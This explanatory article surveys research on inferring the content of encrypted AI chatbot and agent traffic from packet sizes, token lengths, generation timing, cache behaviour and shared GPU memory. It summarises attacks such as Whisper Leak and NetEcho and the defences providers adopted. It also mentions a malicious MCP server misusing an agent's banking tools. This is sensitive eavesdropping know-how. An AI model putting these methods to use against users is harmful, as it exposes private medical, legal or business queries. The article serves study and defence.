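# What an Observer Can Infer About an AI Application Without Reading Its Data

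## Who can watch an AI application, and what is visible without its data?

Traffic analysis is the study of who communicates with whom, how much they send, and when, without reading the messages. It works on AI services because encryption hides the words that pass between a user and a language model but leaves visible the size, direction and time of each packet, and often its destination. Engineers call this information metadata. A side channel is any way that a system's behavior, rather than the content of its messages, reveals information. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy risks in systems built on language models, lists timing, memory use and patterns of input and output as examples.

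An observer may care less about any single message than about operational intent, meaning what a person or organisation is trying to do with an AI application. Suppose a law firm's client is secretly preparing to buy a listed company. An associate gives the background research to an agent, a program in which a language model plans steps and carries them out with tools such as search, code or databases. The agent reads the target's filings, finds out who holds its shares and debt, and works out which competition authorities would need to approve the deal. A trader who learned only that the firm was working on a takeover, and of which company, could profit by buying shares before the announcement.

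### The path of one request

When the associate types a question, the agent's program combines it with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any earlier conversation, then sends this text, called the prompt, to the model's provider. The connection is encrypted with TLS (Transport Layer Security), which also protects web browsing, but anyone on the network path can still see when the upload happened and roughly how large it was.

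That observer can usually also see where the upload went, because the first message of a TLS connection normally includes the server's name unencrypted. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, 2025), a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, defines an extension that encrypts the name. Rescorla notes that unencrypted domain-name lookups or the server's IP address can still reveal the destination.

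The provider's model processes the entire prompt, a stage called prefill, before it starts writing the answer. The delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first token (a word or piece of a word) is the time to first token. Long prompts and busy servers lengthen it. A prefix cache shortens it by storing the results of processing the start of a prompt (its key-value or KV cache) and reusing them when a later prompt begins with the same text. When several customers, or tenants, share one service, a tenant can sometimes tell from its own waiting time that someone else has already sent a prompt with a similar opening. Providers can limit this with a cache salt, a secret value mixed into the cache keys so that only requests with the same value share stored results.

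After prefill, the model produces one token at a time, each depending on those before it. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a study of what encrypted chatbot traffic reveals about its topic, explains that some shortcuts for faster generation make the pace vary with the text. Many services also stream the answer, sending it piece by piece while the model is still generating it. Streaming makes a chatbot feel quick, but it also makes the pace of generation visible in network traffic. If a service sent the answer only once it was complete, an eavesdropper would see little more than its total size and the total delay.

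An agent repeats this loop many times. Instead of text for the associate, the model may produce a tool call, which is a request that gives an outside tool's name and the arguments for it. The program sends the call to the tool, such as a database of company filings, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. Many agents find and call tools on other parties' servers through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

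Who sees these extra connections depends on where the program runs. If it runs on the associate's laptop, the firm's internet provider sees traffic to the model mixed with traffic to the filings site. If it runs in a data centre, the provider sees a single stream between the laptop and the agent, while the filings site's operator sees a visitor from the data centre and may not know that a law firm is involved.

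### How length shows through encryption

Modern encryption scrambles content but does very little to its length. McDonald and Bar Or write the relation as

$$\text{size}(\text{ciphertext}) = \text{size}(\text{plaintext}) + C$$

where the plaintext is the original data, the ciphertext is its encrypted form and C is a small constant.

The constant C comes from the format of TLS, which splits data into records. Each record starts with a short unencrypted header that includes the length of what follows. The IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) defines this length as the total size of the content, any padding, one byte for the content type, and whatever the cipher adds. The ciphers in common use add 16 bytes, so C is 17 when there is no padding.

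Suppose a service wraps each token in 60 bytes of fixed formatting and sends it in its own record, which adds another 17 bytes. Each record is then 77 bytes longer than its token. The model writes "The target is undervalued" as four tokens, which are 3, 7, 3 and 12 bytes long, counting the space before each word after the first. The records on the network measure 80, 84, 80 and 89 bytes. An eavesdropper can learn the 77-byte difference by sending the service a few questions from an ordinary account, then subtract it from each record's size to recover the token lengths.

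Those lengths do not identify the words, since "The market is complicated" fits them equally well. Token lengths are worth collecting because far fewer sensible sentences fit the lengths in a long answer. Grouping tokens reveals less. If the same service put two tokens in each record, the observer would see 87 and 92 bytes and could recover only the combined token lengths, 10 and 15. *NetEcho* (2025), a study of recovering conversations from streamed traffic, also finds that sending one token per packet reveals every token's length, while sending several reveals only their combined length.

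None of this breaks the cipher. According to the IETF standard, observers can analyse the length and timing of encrypted packets, and TLS has no specific defence against this. TLS does let a sender pad any record with extra bytes, and because the padding is encrypted too, an observer cannot tell how much of a record is filler. But padding is optional, and the standard leaves it to others to decide when to pad and by how much.

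### Four places to watch from

The request passes several parties, and their views differ a good deal.

| Observer | In the takeover case | What it can see | What stays out of its sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network path | The firm's internet provider, a government, whoever runs the Wi-Fi in a café | Size, direction and time of packets; usually the destination | The text of prompts, answers and tool calls |
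| Websites the agent visits | A filings site, a newspaper archive | Pages requested from that site, their order and timing, searches typed there, the visitor's network address | The prompt, and visits to unrelated sites |
| The tool provider or gateway | A search service, or a company that relays calls to many tools | Tool names, arguments, results, order and timing | The rest of the conversation, unless the agent copies it into a call |
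| Another tenant of the same service | Any other customer of the model's provider | How fast its own requests come back | Everyone else's traffic |

The network observer sees only metadata, so it needs a trained classifier to infer meaning from the size and timing of traffic. The tool provider is far better placed, because a tool's arguments are partly content. A search for a named company's bonds together with the phrase "change of control" comes close to stating the client's plan, and a reader can see this without statistics. TLS does not hide the call from the tool provider, which is the intended recipient and decrypts it. A gateway that relays calls to many tools can also combine fragments that would mean little to each tool's owner.

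A tool provider that does its job correctly but analyses everything the job lets it see is a semi-honest observer. It has no need to intrude, though some providers do. Du and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a malicious MCP server, posing as a weather service, used a victim's legitimate banking tools to find and extract account balances.

The positions also differ in whether the observer has to act. IETF's *Network-Based Website Fingerprinting* (2020) calls an attacker passive if it can view traffic in transit but cannot add, drop or modify packets. An internet provider recording the law firm's traffic fits that description, and the firm would have no sign of the recording. Another tenant can't observe anything passively, so it has to probe actively by sending its own prompts and timing the replies. The provider's logs record those prompts.

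Probing can also reveal which model stands behind an application. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, contrast their own passive method with LLMmap, a technique that sends an application questions and analyses the answers. Their passive observer has only a list of packets, which they write as

$$F = \{(t_i, s_i, d_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}$$

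with a time, a size and a direction for each packet. In one respect this observer is weaker than a real internet provider, because they withhold network addresses. In another it is stronger. They assume that it always knows where one interaction ends and the next begins, which on a busy office connection would itself take some work.

### From web pages to AI traffic

The method is older than chatbots. Hintz's 2002 paper *Fingerprinting Websites Using Traffic Analysis* described an attack on SafeWeb, a service that fetched web pages for its users and sent them on encrypted, so that governments could not see which sites people were reading. A web page at the time often consisted of dozens of files, and the browser fetched each over a separate connection. An eavesdropper could estimate the size of each file by counting the bytes on its connection, and the list of sizes served as the page's fingerprint.

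Hintz visited five news sites through SafeWeb, then visited them again about an hour later from a different computer. Two recordings of the same site typically agreed exactly on 75% of file sizes, and never on fewer than 45%. Recordings of different sites never had more than two sizes in common. The test was tiny, and Hintz noted that a single-file page probably wouldn't have a unique fingerprint. But in the same year, Sun, Simon and colleagues (2002) examined a large sample of pages in *Statistical Identification of Encrypted Web Browsing Traffic* and found that the number and sizes of the files identified a significant fraction of them quite reliably.

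In *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You*, Dyer, Coull and colleagues (2012) tested nine countermeasures, from random padding to schemes that make one site's packets resemble another's. Against each one, their best classifiers picked the right site out of 128 more than 80% of the time, compared with 0.7% for guessing. Even without individual packet lengths, a simple classifier that used only the total number of bytes sent in each direction could tell two sites apart with 98% accuracy, though its accuracy fell to 41% with 128 candidates.

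In these closed-world tests, every recording belonged to one of the classes the classifier had trained on. For each site, Dyer and colleagues trained on 16 recordings and tested on another four. A real eavesdropper would mostly face traffic from sites outside the training set. Dyer and colleagues concede that this, along with complications such as pages already stored in a browser's cache, may make the attacks less effective in practice. Results can also vary between settings. *I Know Why You Went to the Clinic*, a later study of encrypted web pages, reports that one form of padding cut a classifier's accuracy from 60% to 22%. The same padding had barely reduced that classifier's accuracy in the experiments of Dyer and colleagues.

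A news site's front page sends nearly the same files to everyone within the hour, but a language model may word its answer differently each time, so matching exact sizes is not much use for AI. Fingerprinting an AI service therefore means training a classifier on many labelled recordings until it learns what is typical of a model, an agent or a task. In another closed-world test, Pouryousef and colleagues sent each of 60 prompts to ten models 100 times, producing 60,000 recordings.

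### Scoring the guesses

Accuracy, the share of right answers, is enough when the classes are equally common. When they are not, researchers often report balanced accuracy, which is the share of each class that the classifier gets right, averaged over all classes. Random guessing scores one divided by the number of classes, or 10% with ten models and 50% with two.

The trader in the takeover case has a different problem, which is to find a few relevant sessions among many. Two numbers describe success at that:

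$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

TP (true positives) is the number of real cases the classifier flags, FP (false positives) is the number of false alarms, and FN (false negatives) is the number of real cases it misses. Suppose the trader has recordings of 1,000 sessions, 20 of them about takeovers. A classifier set to flag sparingly flags ten sessions and is right about eight, so its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. If it is set to flag more freely, it flags 60 sessions and catches 18 of the 20. Recall rises to 90%, but precision falls to 30%, so most of the sessions the trader gets are not about takeovers.

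The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, condenses this trade-off into one figure. The curve plots precision against recall at every setting of the classifier, from the strictest to the most lenient, and a perfect classifier has an area of 100%. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUPRC about equal to the share of real cases in the test data, which for the trader is 2%. McDonald and Bar Or collected 10,000 recordings on their target topic and up to 11,716 on other subjects, and they give chance as 50%. An AUPRC of 60% would therefore be a striking result on the trader's recordings but a poor one on theirs. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of real cases in all the traffic observed. As real cases become rarer, precision falls even if the classifier gets no worse.

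## What can an eavesdropper learn about a conversation from packet sizes and timing?

Researchers have used the sizes and times of encrypted packets to guess the wording of a chatbot's reply, detect whether a user asked about a chosen topic, and reconstruct a whole exchange, including the user's question. Detecting a topic works much better than the other two. Attempts to recover the wording succeed less often than their headline figures suggest.

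### From token lengths to sentences

The earliest of these attacks went after the wording. At the start of 2024 many chatbots streamed their replies with no padding, and Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, list ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude among them. In the OpenAI and Microsoft services that they attacked, each message carried the entire reply so far plus some fixed metadata. The messages therefore grew steadily, and the length of each token was the difference between one message and the one before:

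$$t_i = |m_i| - |m_{i-1}|$$

Here $|m_i|$ is the size of the message that adds the i-th token, and $t_i$ is that token's length in characters. The steady growth also shows where a reply begins in the traffic.

Many sentences can fit the same lengths. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a sentence that begins "She has a" and has gaps for a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun, which can be filled grammatically in nearly 800,000 ways. A language model can rank these completions by likelihood, so the attack trains a model to translate the lengths into English as if they were a foreign language.

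The attack first splits the reply into segments of roughly a sentence each. It cuts at tokens one character long, which are almost always punctuation marks. A word's token includes the space before it, so even "a" is two characters long. Any segment shorter than ten tokens is joined to the next. A version of T5, a language model suited to translation, then generates text to fit the token lengths in each segment. Weiss and colleagues trained one copy for the first segment of a reply and another for the later ones. The second copy also receives the guess at the previous segment, since instructions for applying itch cream may well be followed by how often to apply it. Each copy generates several guesses, and the attack keeps the most probable.

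The attack's success depended heavily on the training text. Weiss and colleagues used 570,000 general inquiries from UltraChat, a public collection of dialogues with OpenAI's GPT-4. After training on GPT-4's replies, the attack found the topic of 53% of opening segments, compared with about 5% after training on ordinary web text. Chatbot replies are repetitive: they open with stock phrases ("Certainly! Here's a simple and classic recipe for") and often restate the question before answering it, which also reveals part of the prompt.

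On 10,000 test replies, the attack reconstructed 27% of opening segments almost exactly and identified the topic of 53%. For whole replies, the figures were 9% and 38%. The abstract presents the opening-segment figures as shares of all responses, which makes the attack sound stronger than it was. An earlier version of the paper, by Weiss and colleagues in March 2024, gave 29% and 55%, which still circulate.

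Weiss and colleagues count a reconstruction as having "found the topic" if it scores above 0.5 for similarity to the real sentence. A separate model turns both sentences into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, with 1 for a perfect match. The threshold comes from a survey in which 100 people judged 50 pairs of sentences, and most respondents thought that pairs above about 0.5 gave away the content or topic. But a reconstruction can pass and still mislead an eavesdropper about the user's health problem. For a reply that began "Alcohol consumption can have a harmful effect on liver function", the reconstruction had "sleep patterns" in place of the liver and scored 0.66.

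The attack was even less successful on real traffic. Its success rate for opening segments was 53% on OpenAI's marketplace of custom chatbots, 38% on ChatGPT in a browser and 41% on Copilot, even though it had not been trained on Copilot replies. The rate fell to 18% on OpenAI's API, which other programs use to call a model, because the API sent tokens in pairs. It was 28% on topics outside the training data.

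Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also hosts AI models, adds two reasons for caution in *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*. Its engineers could reproduce the researchers' examples, but accuracy "varied immensely" when they tried other replies and models. They also point out that the eavesdropper cannot check a guess, and so cannot tell a near-perfect sentence from one in which only the conjunctions are right. They still thought the risk worth fixing, and added filler of random length to every streamed message. OpenAI padded its web chatbot's messages and, according to *NetEcho*, also replaced the API's fixed pairs with groups of varying size, which this attack cannot handle.

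### Detecting one topic among many

McDonald and Bar Or's Whisper Leak attack uses a classifier to detect whether a reply answers a question on a chosen topic, without recovering the wording. The classifier can work from the overall pattern of packet sizes and times, even when the eavesdropper cannot determine the lengths of individual tokens.

The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as their target topic. They had a language model write 100 phrasings of the question, ranging from "Is it a no-no to launder money?" to "What are the legal precedents related to money laundering cases?", and sent each phrasing 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. For comparison, they asked 11,716 unrelated questions, once each, from the question-and-answer site Quora, on subjects such as rainbows and coding bootcamps. They added spaces at random points to make every query slightly different,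 so that a provider's cache would not distort the timing. They also set the models to vary their answers. From each reply, they kept only the sizes of the encrypted records and the times between them.

McDonald and Bar Or then trained three kinds of classifier to separate the money-laundering replies from the rest. LightGBM builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence in order and carries information forward. The third is a small version of BERT, a language model. To adapt it to traffic, they sorted sizes and gaps into 50 bins each and gave every bin its own token, so the model could process traffic as it would text. For each trial, they held back 20 of the 100 phrasings from training so that they could test the classifiers on unfamiliar wordings. The scores are medians over five trials.

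McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models exceed 98% AUPRC, where guessing would score about 50%. Their model-by-model results instead show 17 above 97%, with 12 of those above 98% and one at exactly 98%. Either way, most services leaked the topic almost completely. Google's Gemini models leaked less, at 82% to 84%, and Amazon's two Nova models less still, at 71% and 78%. The table gives a selection of models, with the best score any classifier reached from sizes alone, from timing alone, and overall.

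| Service | Tokens per message (estimate) | Sizes alone | Timing alone | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 100.0% |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.0% | 67.4% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, from OpenAI | 1.0 | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, from Microsoft | 1.0 | 93.2% | 81.8% | 93.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
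| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 81.6% | 82.8% | 83.5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.0 | 74.9% | 57.6% | 77.5% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 2.2 | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

For most models, packet sizes revealed more than timing, probably because sizes depend on little except the text. The phrase "money laundering" adds the same run of bytes every time it appears, however busy the server is. The gaps between messages also depend on the text, but server load and network delays add noise. The amount leaked depends on the host as well as the model. GPT-4o mini leaked more from OpenAI's servers than from Microsoft's.

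Sending tokens in groups weakens the size signal without removing it. The total length of a group still depends on its words, and totals can be enough for a classifier to recognise a topic. The number of groups also reveals roughly how long the answer is. Qwen2.5 Plus sent more than four tokens at a time, and a classifier still scored 99%. Very large groups weakened the signal more. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time, and the timing of its groups was slightly more informative than their sizes. On Claude 3 Haiku, a classifier scored about 80% with either sizes or timing alone, and 91% with both.

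McDonald and Bar Or suggest that the lower scores may come from more aggressive token grouping or from differences in the models' design. Grouping is a plausible explanation for Gemini's lower scores, but it cannot explain Nova Pro's, because they estimate that Nova Pro sent one token per message. They do not explain why Nova Pro's scores were lower.

These scores are impressive, but the test was narrow. The 100 phrasings were nearly the same question in different words, and the replies must have had much in common. The unrelated questions came from all over Quora, so the experiment does not show whether the classifier could tell money laundering from, say, tax evasion. A trader eavesdropping on a law firm for news of takeovers would need to make a similarly fine distinction, between a lawyer asking when a merger needs approval and one asking about another part of company law. McDonald and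 Bar Or can also only project how well the attack would work if one conversation in ten thousand were about the target topic.

In other respects the test may understate the risk. In an extended collection of 121,111 recordings of GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers, every classifier improved as its training data grew. The test also covered only single questions, and a long conversation would give an eavesdropper more evidence.

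### Rebuilding the question as well as the answer

*NetEcho* is the most ambitious of the three because it tries to recover the user's prompt as well as the reply. The prompt normally travels as a single upload, so the attack must infer it from the reply.

An eavesdropper can combine the number of tokens that arrive together with the length in characters of each token or group. The number varies with the text on services that use shortcuts to generate several tokens at once. Sometimes a single packet gives both. On DeepSeek's API, each token came with 264 bytes of fixed formatting, so an 804-byte packet held three tokens, with 792 bytes of formatting and 12 characters of text.

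The attack then runs as follows:

1. The eavesdropper uses the application as an ordinary customer, asks it thousands of questions on the subject of interest, and stores each conversation together with its traffic.
2. When the victim's traffic comes in, a classifier picks the likeliest topic, and a retrieval model finds the stored conversations whose traffic looks most similar.
3. A language model on the eavesdropper's own machine writes a reply, using those conversations as examples. The attack steers it away from any token whose length does not fit the victim's traffic. Where the service groups tokens, only each group's total has to fit.
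4. A reasoning model guesses the prompt. It receives the reconstructed reply and the stored prompts, ordered from the least to the most similar, and continues the trend with a few candidates of its own.
5. The eavesdropper sends those candidates to the real application and compares the resulting traffic with the victim's. Good matches join the stored conversations, and the process repeats, up to three times.

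The last step partly addresses Cloudflare's objection that an eavesdropper can't check a guess. A guessed prompt is more likely to be right if it produces traffic very similar to the victim's, but a match isn't proof, because many different conversations can produce the same traffic.

*NetEcho* sorts AI services into seven common setups and attacks six of them. In the table, topic accuracy is the share of conversations that the classifier matched to the correct topic from a list of ten medical or ten legal topics, so random guessing would score 10%.

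| Set-up | Protection | Topic accuracy, medical | Topic accuracy, legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | None; one token per packet | 98% | 93% |
| DeepSeek's API | Groups of one to three tokens | 94% | 89% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o API | Groups of about two tokens | 73% | 81% |
| A chatbot built on a GPT model | OpenAI groups tokens, but the chatbot passes them on singly | 92% | 89% |
| A chatbot built on a padded service (simulated) | The service pads tokens, but the chatbot drops the padding | 92% | 90% |
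| An API run on the open-source program vLLM (simulated) | Groups of varying size | 87% | 86% |
| The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chatbots | Grouping and padding all the way to the user | Not attacked | Not attacked |

A chatbot built on another company's model can expose its users' conversations to this kind of analysis even if the model's provider groups or pads the tokens it sends. The company that runs the chatbot unpacks the tokens and streams them to its users one by one, so an eavesdropper near the user records traffic that no longer has the provider's protection. *NetEcho* found this behavior in a popular open-source toolkit for building websites, and it names specialist medical and legal assistants as typical of this set-up.

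*NetEcho* reports how closely an attack's reconstructed text matched the original in 1,200 conversations. On medical data, replies scored 65% for similarity and prompts scored 80%. On legal data, replies scored 80% and prompts 55%. Each score is an average over measures of matching characters, matching words and meaning. The paper describes these scores as percentages of text recovered, which makes the recovery look better than it was. It counts a conversation as a success at 50% similarity, and by that standard the attack succeeded about 95% of the time.

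That standard was very easy to meet on the medical data. The prompts came from a set of synthetic patients, and each asked which disease on a list best fitted some symptoms, so they were all much alike. The stored prompts that the attack retrieved as examples already averaged about 80% similarity to the victim's prompt, and reconstruction added very little. An eavesdropper could therefore get a high score without learning any symptom particular to the patient.

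The legal data, clauses from real contracts, made for a fairer test. With DeepSeek's chatbot, the reconstructed replies were 114% closer to the real ones than the retrieved examples were, measured by matching characters, and 12% closer in meaning. With the GPT-4o API, they were only 18% closer in matching characters and were 6% worse than the examples in meaning. The API sent about two tokens at a time, which hid most of the wording, but a classifier still identified the topic correctly 81% of the time. Prompts were harder to reconstruct throughout, and even after three rounds the reconstructions averaged only a little over 50% similarity.

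*NetEcho* extended the legal test to 100 topics, some far more common than others, using 80,000 queries that cost $1,000. The classifier still picked the right topic 92% of the time for the GPT-based chatbot and 80% of the time for the API.

Of the deployed defences, *NetEcho* tests grouping on live services and, in a simulation, padding that never reaches the user. It does not test an attack on the chatbots whose traffic OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pad themselves. Another of its simulations suggests that padding that does reach the user would leave the eavesdropper with only the number of tokens per group. On the GPT-4o API, an attack using only that number did no better than guessing.

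### What the eavesdropper has to bring

All three attacks need replies from the target service, or from one that writes like it, and anyone can collect these through an ordinary account. They differ in how much else they need.

| | Guessing the reply | Detecting a topic | Rebuilding the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 570,000 public dialogues | About 21,700 replies from each service, for one topic | Thousands of replies from each application; 80,000 for 100 topics |
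| Use of the service during the attack | None | None | Sends guessed prompts and compares the traffic |
| What the traffic must show | Lengths of single tokens, or of small groups | Sizes and times of messages, even in groups | Token lengths, or group totals with token counts |
| Result | Likely wording, on the right topic for 38% of whole replies | A yes or no on one topic | A topic, a rough reply and a rougher prompt |

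These attacks take modest resources. Weiss and colleagues trained their two models in about 12 days on a single type of graphics card, and *NetEcho* reports spending $55 on commercial models, plus about 150 hours of computing on local machines to attack the 1,200 conversations. But each classifier has a narrow use. A Whisper Leak classifier for money laundering can't detect conversations about takeovers, and McDonald and Bar Or trained a separate one for each service. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved AI agents on their employees' computers, lists similar drawbacks for defenders. Traffic analysis needs a recording point on the network path and a trained model for every provider, and it produces a probability that isn't linked to a particular user.

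For the trader in the takeover case, detecting the topic is the realistic option. A classifier might pick out sessions about merger approvals, but it would not name the company. Attacks that reconstruct wording could in principle reveal the name, and Weiss and colleagues found that theirs often got well-known names such as "Yellowstone National Park" exactly right. But a model is unlikely to reconstruct the name of an obscure takeover target if that name rarely or never appeared in its training data.

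The figures from all three studies describe commercial services as they were in 2024 and 2025. Providers have since replaced the models tested, and several have changed their traffic too. McDonald and Bar Or made their recordings before OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced fixes in the second half of 2025. In a more recent benchmark, from September 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues ran ten small open models on their own server. Using only the traffic of the replies, a classifier sorted prompts into six types, such as summarising or writing code, and was right 67% of the time, against 17% for guessing. The server sent each piece of text in a separate message as soon as the model produced it, so the result is a guide to services that still stream this way but is of little use for judging those that now pad or group their replies.

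## Why does the speed of a model's answer reveal anything about its content?

A language model that does the same amount of work for every token writes at a nearly steady pace whatever the subject. Many techniques for running models more efficiently do less work on predictable text, so the pace depends on the content. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, distinguish these from older methods such as storing a model's numbers at lower precision, which speeds up every answer equally and so reveals nothing about the content. They list eight techniques whose speed varies with the text and consider all eight vulnerable. Even without these techniques, the total time shows roughly how many tokens the model wrote, which can also be revealing.

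### How drafting ahead changes the pace

Speculative decoding pairs the large model with a small, fast one. The large model generates tokens one at a time, but it can check several drafted tokens in a single pass, which takes about as long as generating one. In each round, the small model drafts a few tokens and the large model checks them together. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own. If it accepts them all, it adds the next token. Each round therefore produces one more token than the number of drafted tokens accepted.

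Suppose the small model drafts three tokens per round, and each round takes 50 milliseconds, with 10 for drafting and 40 for checking. The law firm's associate has asked what the takeover requires. The model has written "The deal needs" and is about to continue with "the approval of the shareholders of Norvane Marine". The invented name Norvane takes two tokens.

| Round | Draft | Drafts accepted | Large model adds | Tokens produced |
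|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the, approval, of | 3 | the | 4 |
| 2 | shareholders, of, the | 2 | Nor | 3 |
| 3 | way, and, its | 0 | vane | 1 |
| 4 | and, its, board | 0 | Marine | 1 |

The nine tokens take 200 milliseconds, whereas the large model alone would have taken 360. If the service sends each round's tokens in one packet, an eavesdropper sees two large packets and then two small ones. If it sends every token separately, the eavesdropper sees a burst of four packets, a pause, a burst of three, and then single packets with pauses between them. Either way, the stock legal phrase comes out fast and the unfamiliar name slowly. The pattern does not reveal the name, but the same question tends to produce a similar pattern each time, and an eavesdropper who has recorded it before may recognise it.

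### What eavesdroppers learned from drafted text

Carlini and Nasr first checked whether commercial services behaved this way. They timed the first 100 tokens of GPT-4's replies to easy requests, such as counting to 100, and to harder ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. The June 2023 version was equally fast on both. The GPT-4 Turbo release of April 2024 was twice as fast on the easy requests as on the harder ones. They could not tell which technique OpenAI was using, but they did not need to know this for the attack.

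Researchers trained a classifier to tell a request for the first 50 numbers from a request for 50 random numbers. It was 94.7% accurate on GPT-3.5. On Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, it was only 60% accurate at first, because the server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, which obscured their timing. Accuracy rose to 100% once the researchers used packet sizes to count the tokens in each packet.

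Counting and random numbers differ in predictability about as much as two requests can, so conversations about medicine and programming were a more realistic test. On open models running on the researchers' own server, the classifier identified the subject between 89.5% and 99.8% of the time after several exchanges, depending on the speed-up technique. On ChatGPT's website, after a single message, it was right 79% of the time with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o, compared with 50% for guessing. It also identified the language of a story from ten candidates about half the time. The website results used packet sizes as well as timing, so they do not show how much can be inferred from speed alone.

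The timing patterns could also go out of date. A classifier trained on Claude still worked a month later, but the accuracy of one trained on GPT-3.5 suddenly fell to chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

An attacker who can add text to the victim's prompt can learn much more. Such an attacker could be a company whose research tool sends users' questions to another firm's model. Carlini and Nasr hid a number in a prompt on their own system and appended an awkwardly worded question about whether it began with a particular digit. The small model always drafted "no". When the guessed digit was right, the large model usually rejected the draft, and the second token came late. The best wording produced this delay 97% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain version of the question.

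In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used packet sizes to estimate how many tokens each round produced. Acting as eavesdroppers on a medical chatbot, they recorded its replies to 50 questions up to 30 times each, then trained a classifier to identify the question from a new recording. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. They tested four ways of drafting at different settings of temperature, which controls how much a model varies its wording.

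| Technique | Where the drafts come from | Accuracy, low temperature (0.3) | Accuracy, high temperature (1.0) | Best accuracy on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of past conversations | 100% | 99.6% | 40% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% | 20% |
| LADE | Phrases the model has already produced | 91.6% | 61.2% | 18.8% |
| EAGLE | The large model's internal features | 77.6% | 24% | Not tested |

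The high scores depend on the eavesdropper having recorded the exact question beforehand. Real users phrase their own questions, so the last column better shows what an eavesdropper could expect, though even there the eavesdropper had to choose among only 50 questions.

Speculative decoding leaks more through the number of tokens that arrive together than through their timing, consistent with McDonald and Bar Or's results. Using a server more than 1,500 miles away, Wei and colleagues identified 77.6% of questions from packet sizes but only 14.4% from the gaps between packets, and 6.4% when they simulated a busy server. Padding every token to the same length does not hide the number of tokens, because a packet with four tokens is still larger than a packet with one. In a test of this defence, the classifier still identified more than half of the questions.

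A follow-up, *Wiretapping LLMs* (Soleimani, Jia and colleagues, 2025), used both sizes and timing to infer private details from medical and financial applications, with an accuracy of 71–92% on vLLM and 50–90% on ChatGPT.

Any customer can exploit a further weakness in REST. Its drafts come from stored text, so when several tokens arrive together in a customer's own reply, the accepted drafts must appear in the store. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours by steering the model towards phrases they had already found. Their store held public conversations, but a provider that filled one with its customers' conversations would expose parts of them to other customers.

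### Counting tokens with a clock

A service can also leak if it drafts nothing and sends each answer in one piece. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, start from the fact that a model takes about the same time over each token. The total time is then roughly

$$T \approx T_{\text{first}} + n \cdot t$$

where $T_{\text{first}}$ is the time to first token, $n$ is the number of tokens and $t$ is the time per token. An eavesdropper can measure $T_{\text{first}}$ and $t$ from an ordinary account, and then work out $n$ from the length of the victim's wait.

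The number of tokens can reveal the language of a translation, because models split some languages into many more tokens than others. Suppose a model takes 0.2 seconds to start answering and then 0.02 seconds per token. The associate sends two English sentences of 120 bytes each to be translated, and both translations are 140 bytes long. The first takes 1.0 second, so it has (1.0 − 0.2) / 0.02 = 40 tokens, or 3.5 bytes per token. The second takes 1.8 seconds, so it has 80 tokens, or 1.75 bytes per token. If the eavesdropper knows that this model averages about 3.5 bytes per token in Spanish and 1.75 in Korean, the second translation is probably Korean. That would give the trader a clue about the country involved in the deal.

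Zhang and colleagues tested this on three translation models, with 10 to 13 possible languages. Using response times and message lengths from 50 requests by the same user, they identified the language with an average precision of 76% to 83%. They were always right about Russian and Chinese but often confused Spanish with related languages. With exact token counts for one of the models, precision from a single request was only 48%. The server handled one request at a time, so the timings had unusually little noise.

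The same method can reveal which of two classes a model assigned to a text if the model also explains its choice, because its explanations may be longer for one class. When asked whether two arguments were similar, Google's Gemma 2 wrote more if the answer was no. Across 12 such tasks, exact token counts revealed the class 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The success rate rose by about 15 points when the prompt included sample answers that exaggerated the difference in length. The headline results come from such prompts, including 74.7% for GPT-4o, based on timing over the internet.

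On GPT-4o, the correlation between time and token count was only 0.37, compared with at least 0.987 on the researchers' own machine. Zhang and colleagues suspect that speculative decoding and server load weakened the correlation. They partly corrected for the noise by sending their own requests every minute to measure the service's current speed.

Another tenant on the same server can time a model's answer without seeing any network traffic. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) acted as a tenant renting one graphics processor (GPU) while the victim's model ran on another. The two GPUs shared a memory controller, so the attacker's memory reads slowed down while the model was writing. The researchers could rank answers by length almost perfectly from the length of each slowdown. They could also tell refusals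 from ordinary answers with up to 95.5% balanced accuracy when the model's refusals were short. But the method failed on about a third of new runs, and it detected nothing on a production set-up that moved data in short bursts.

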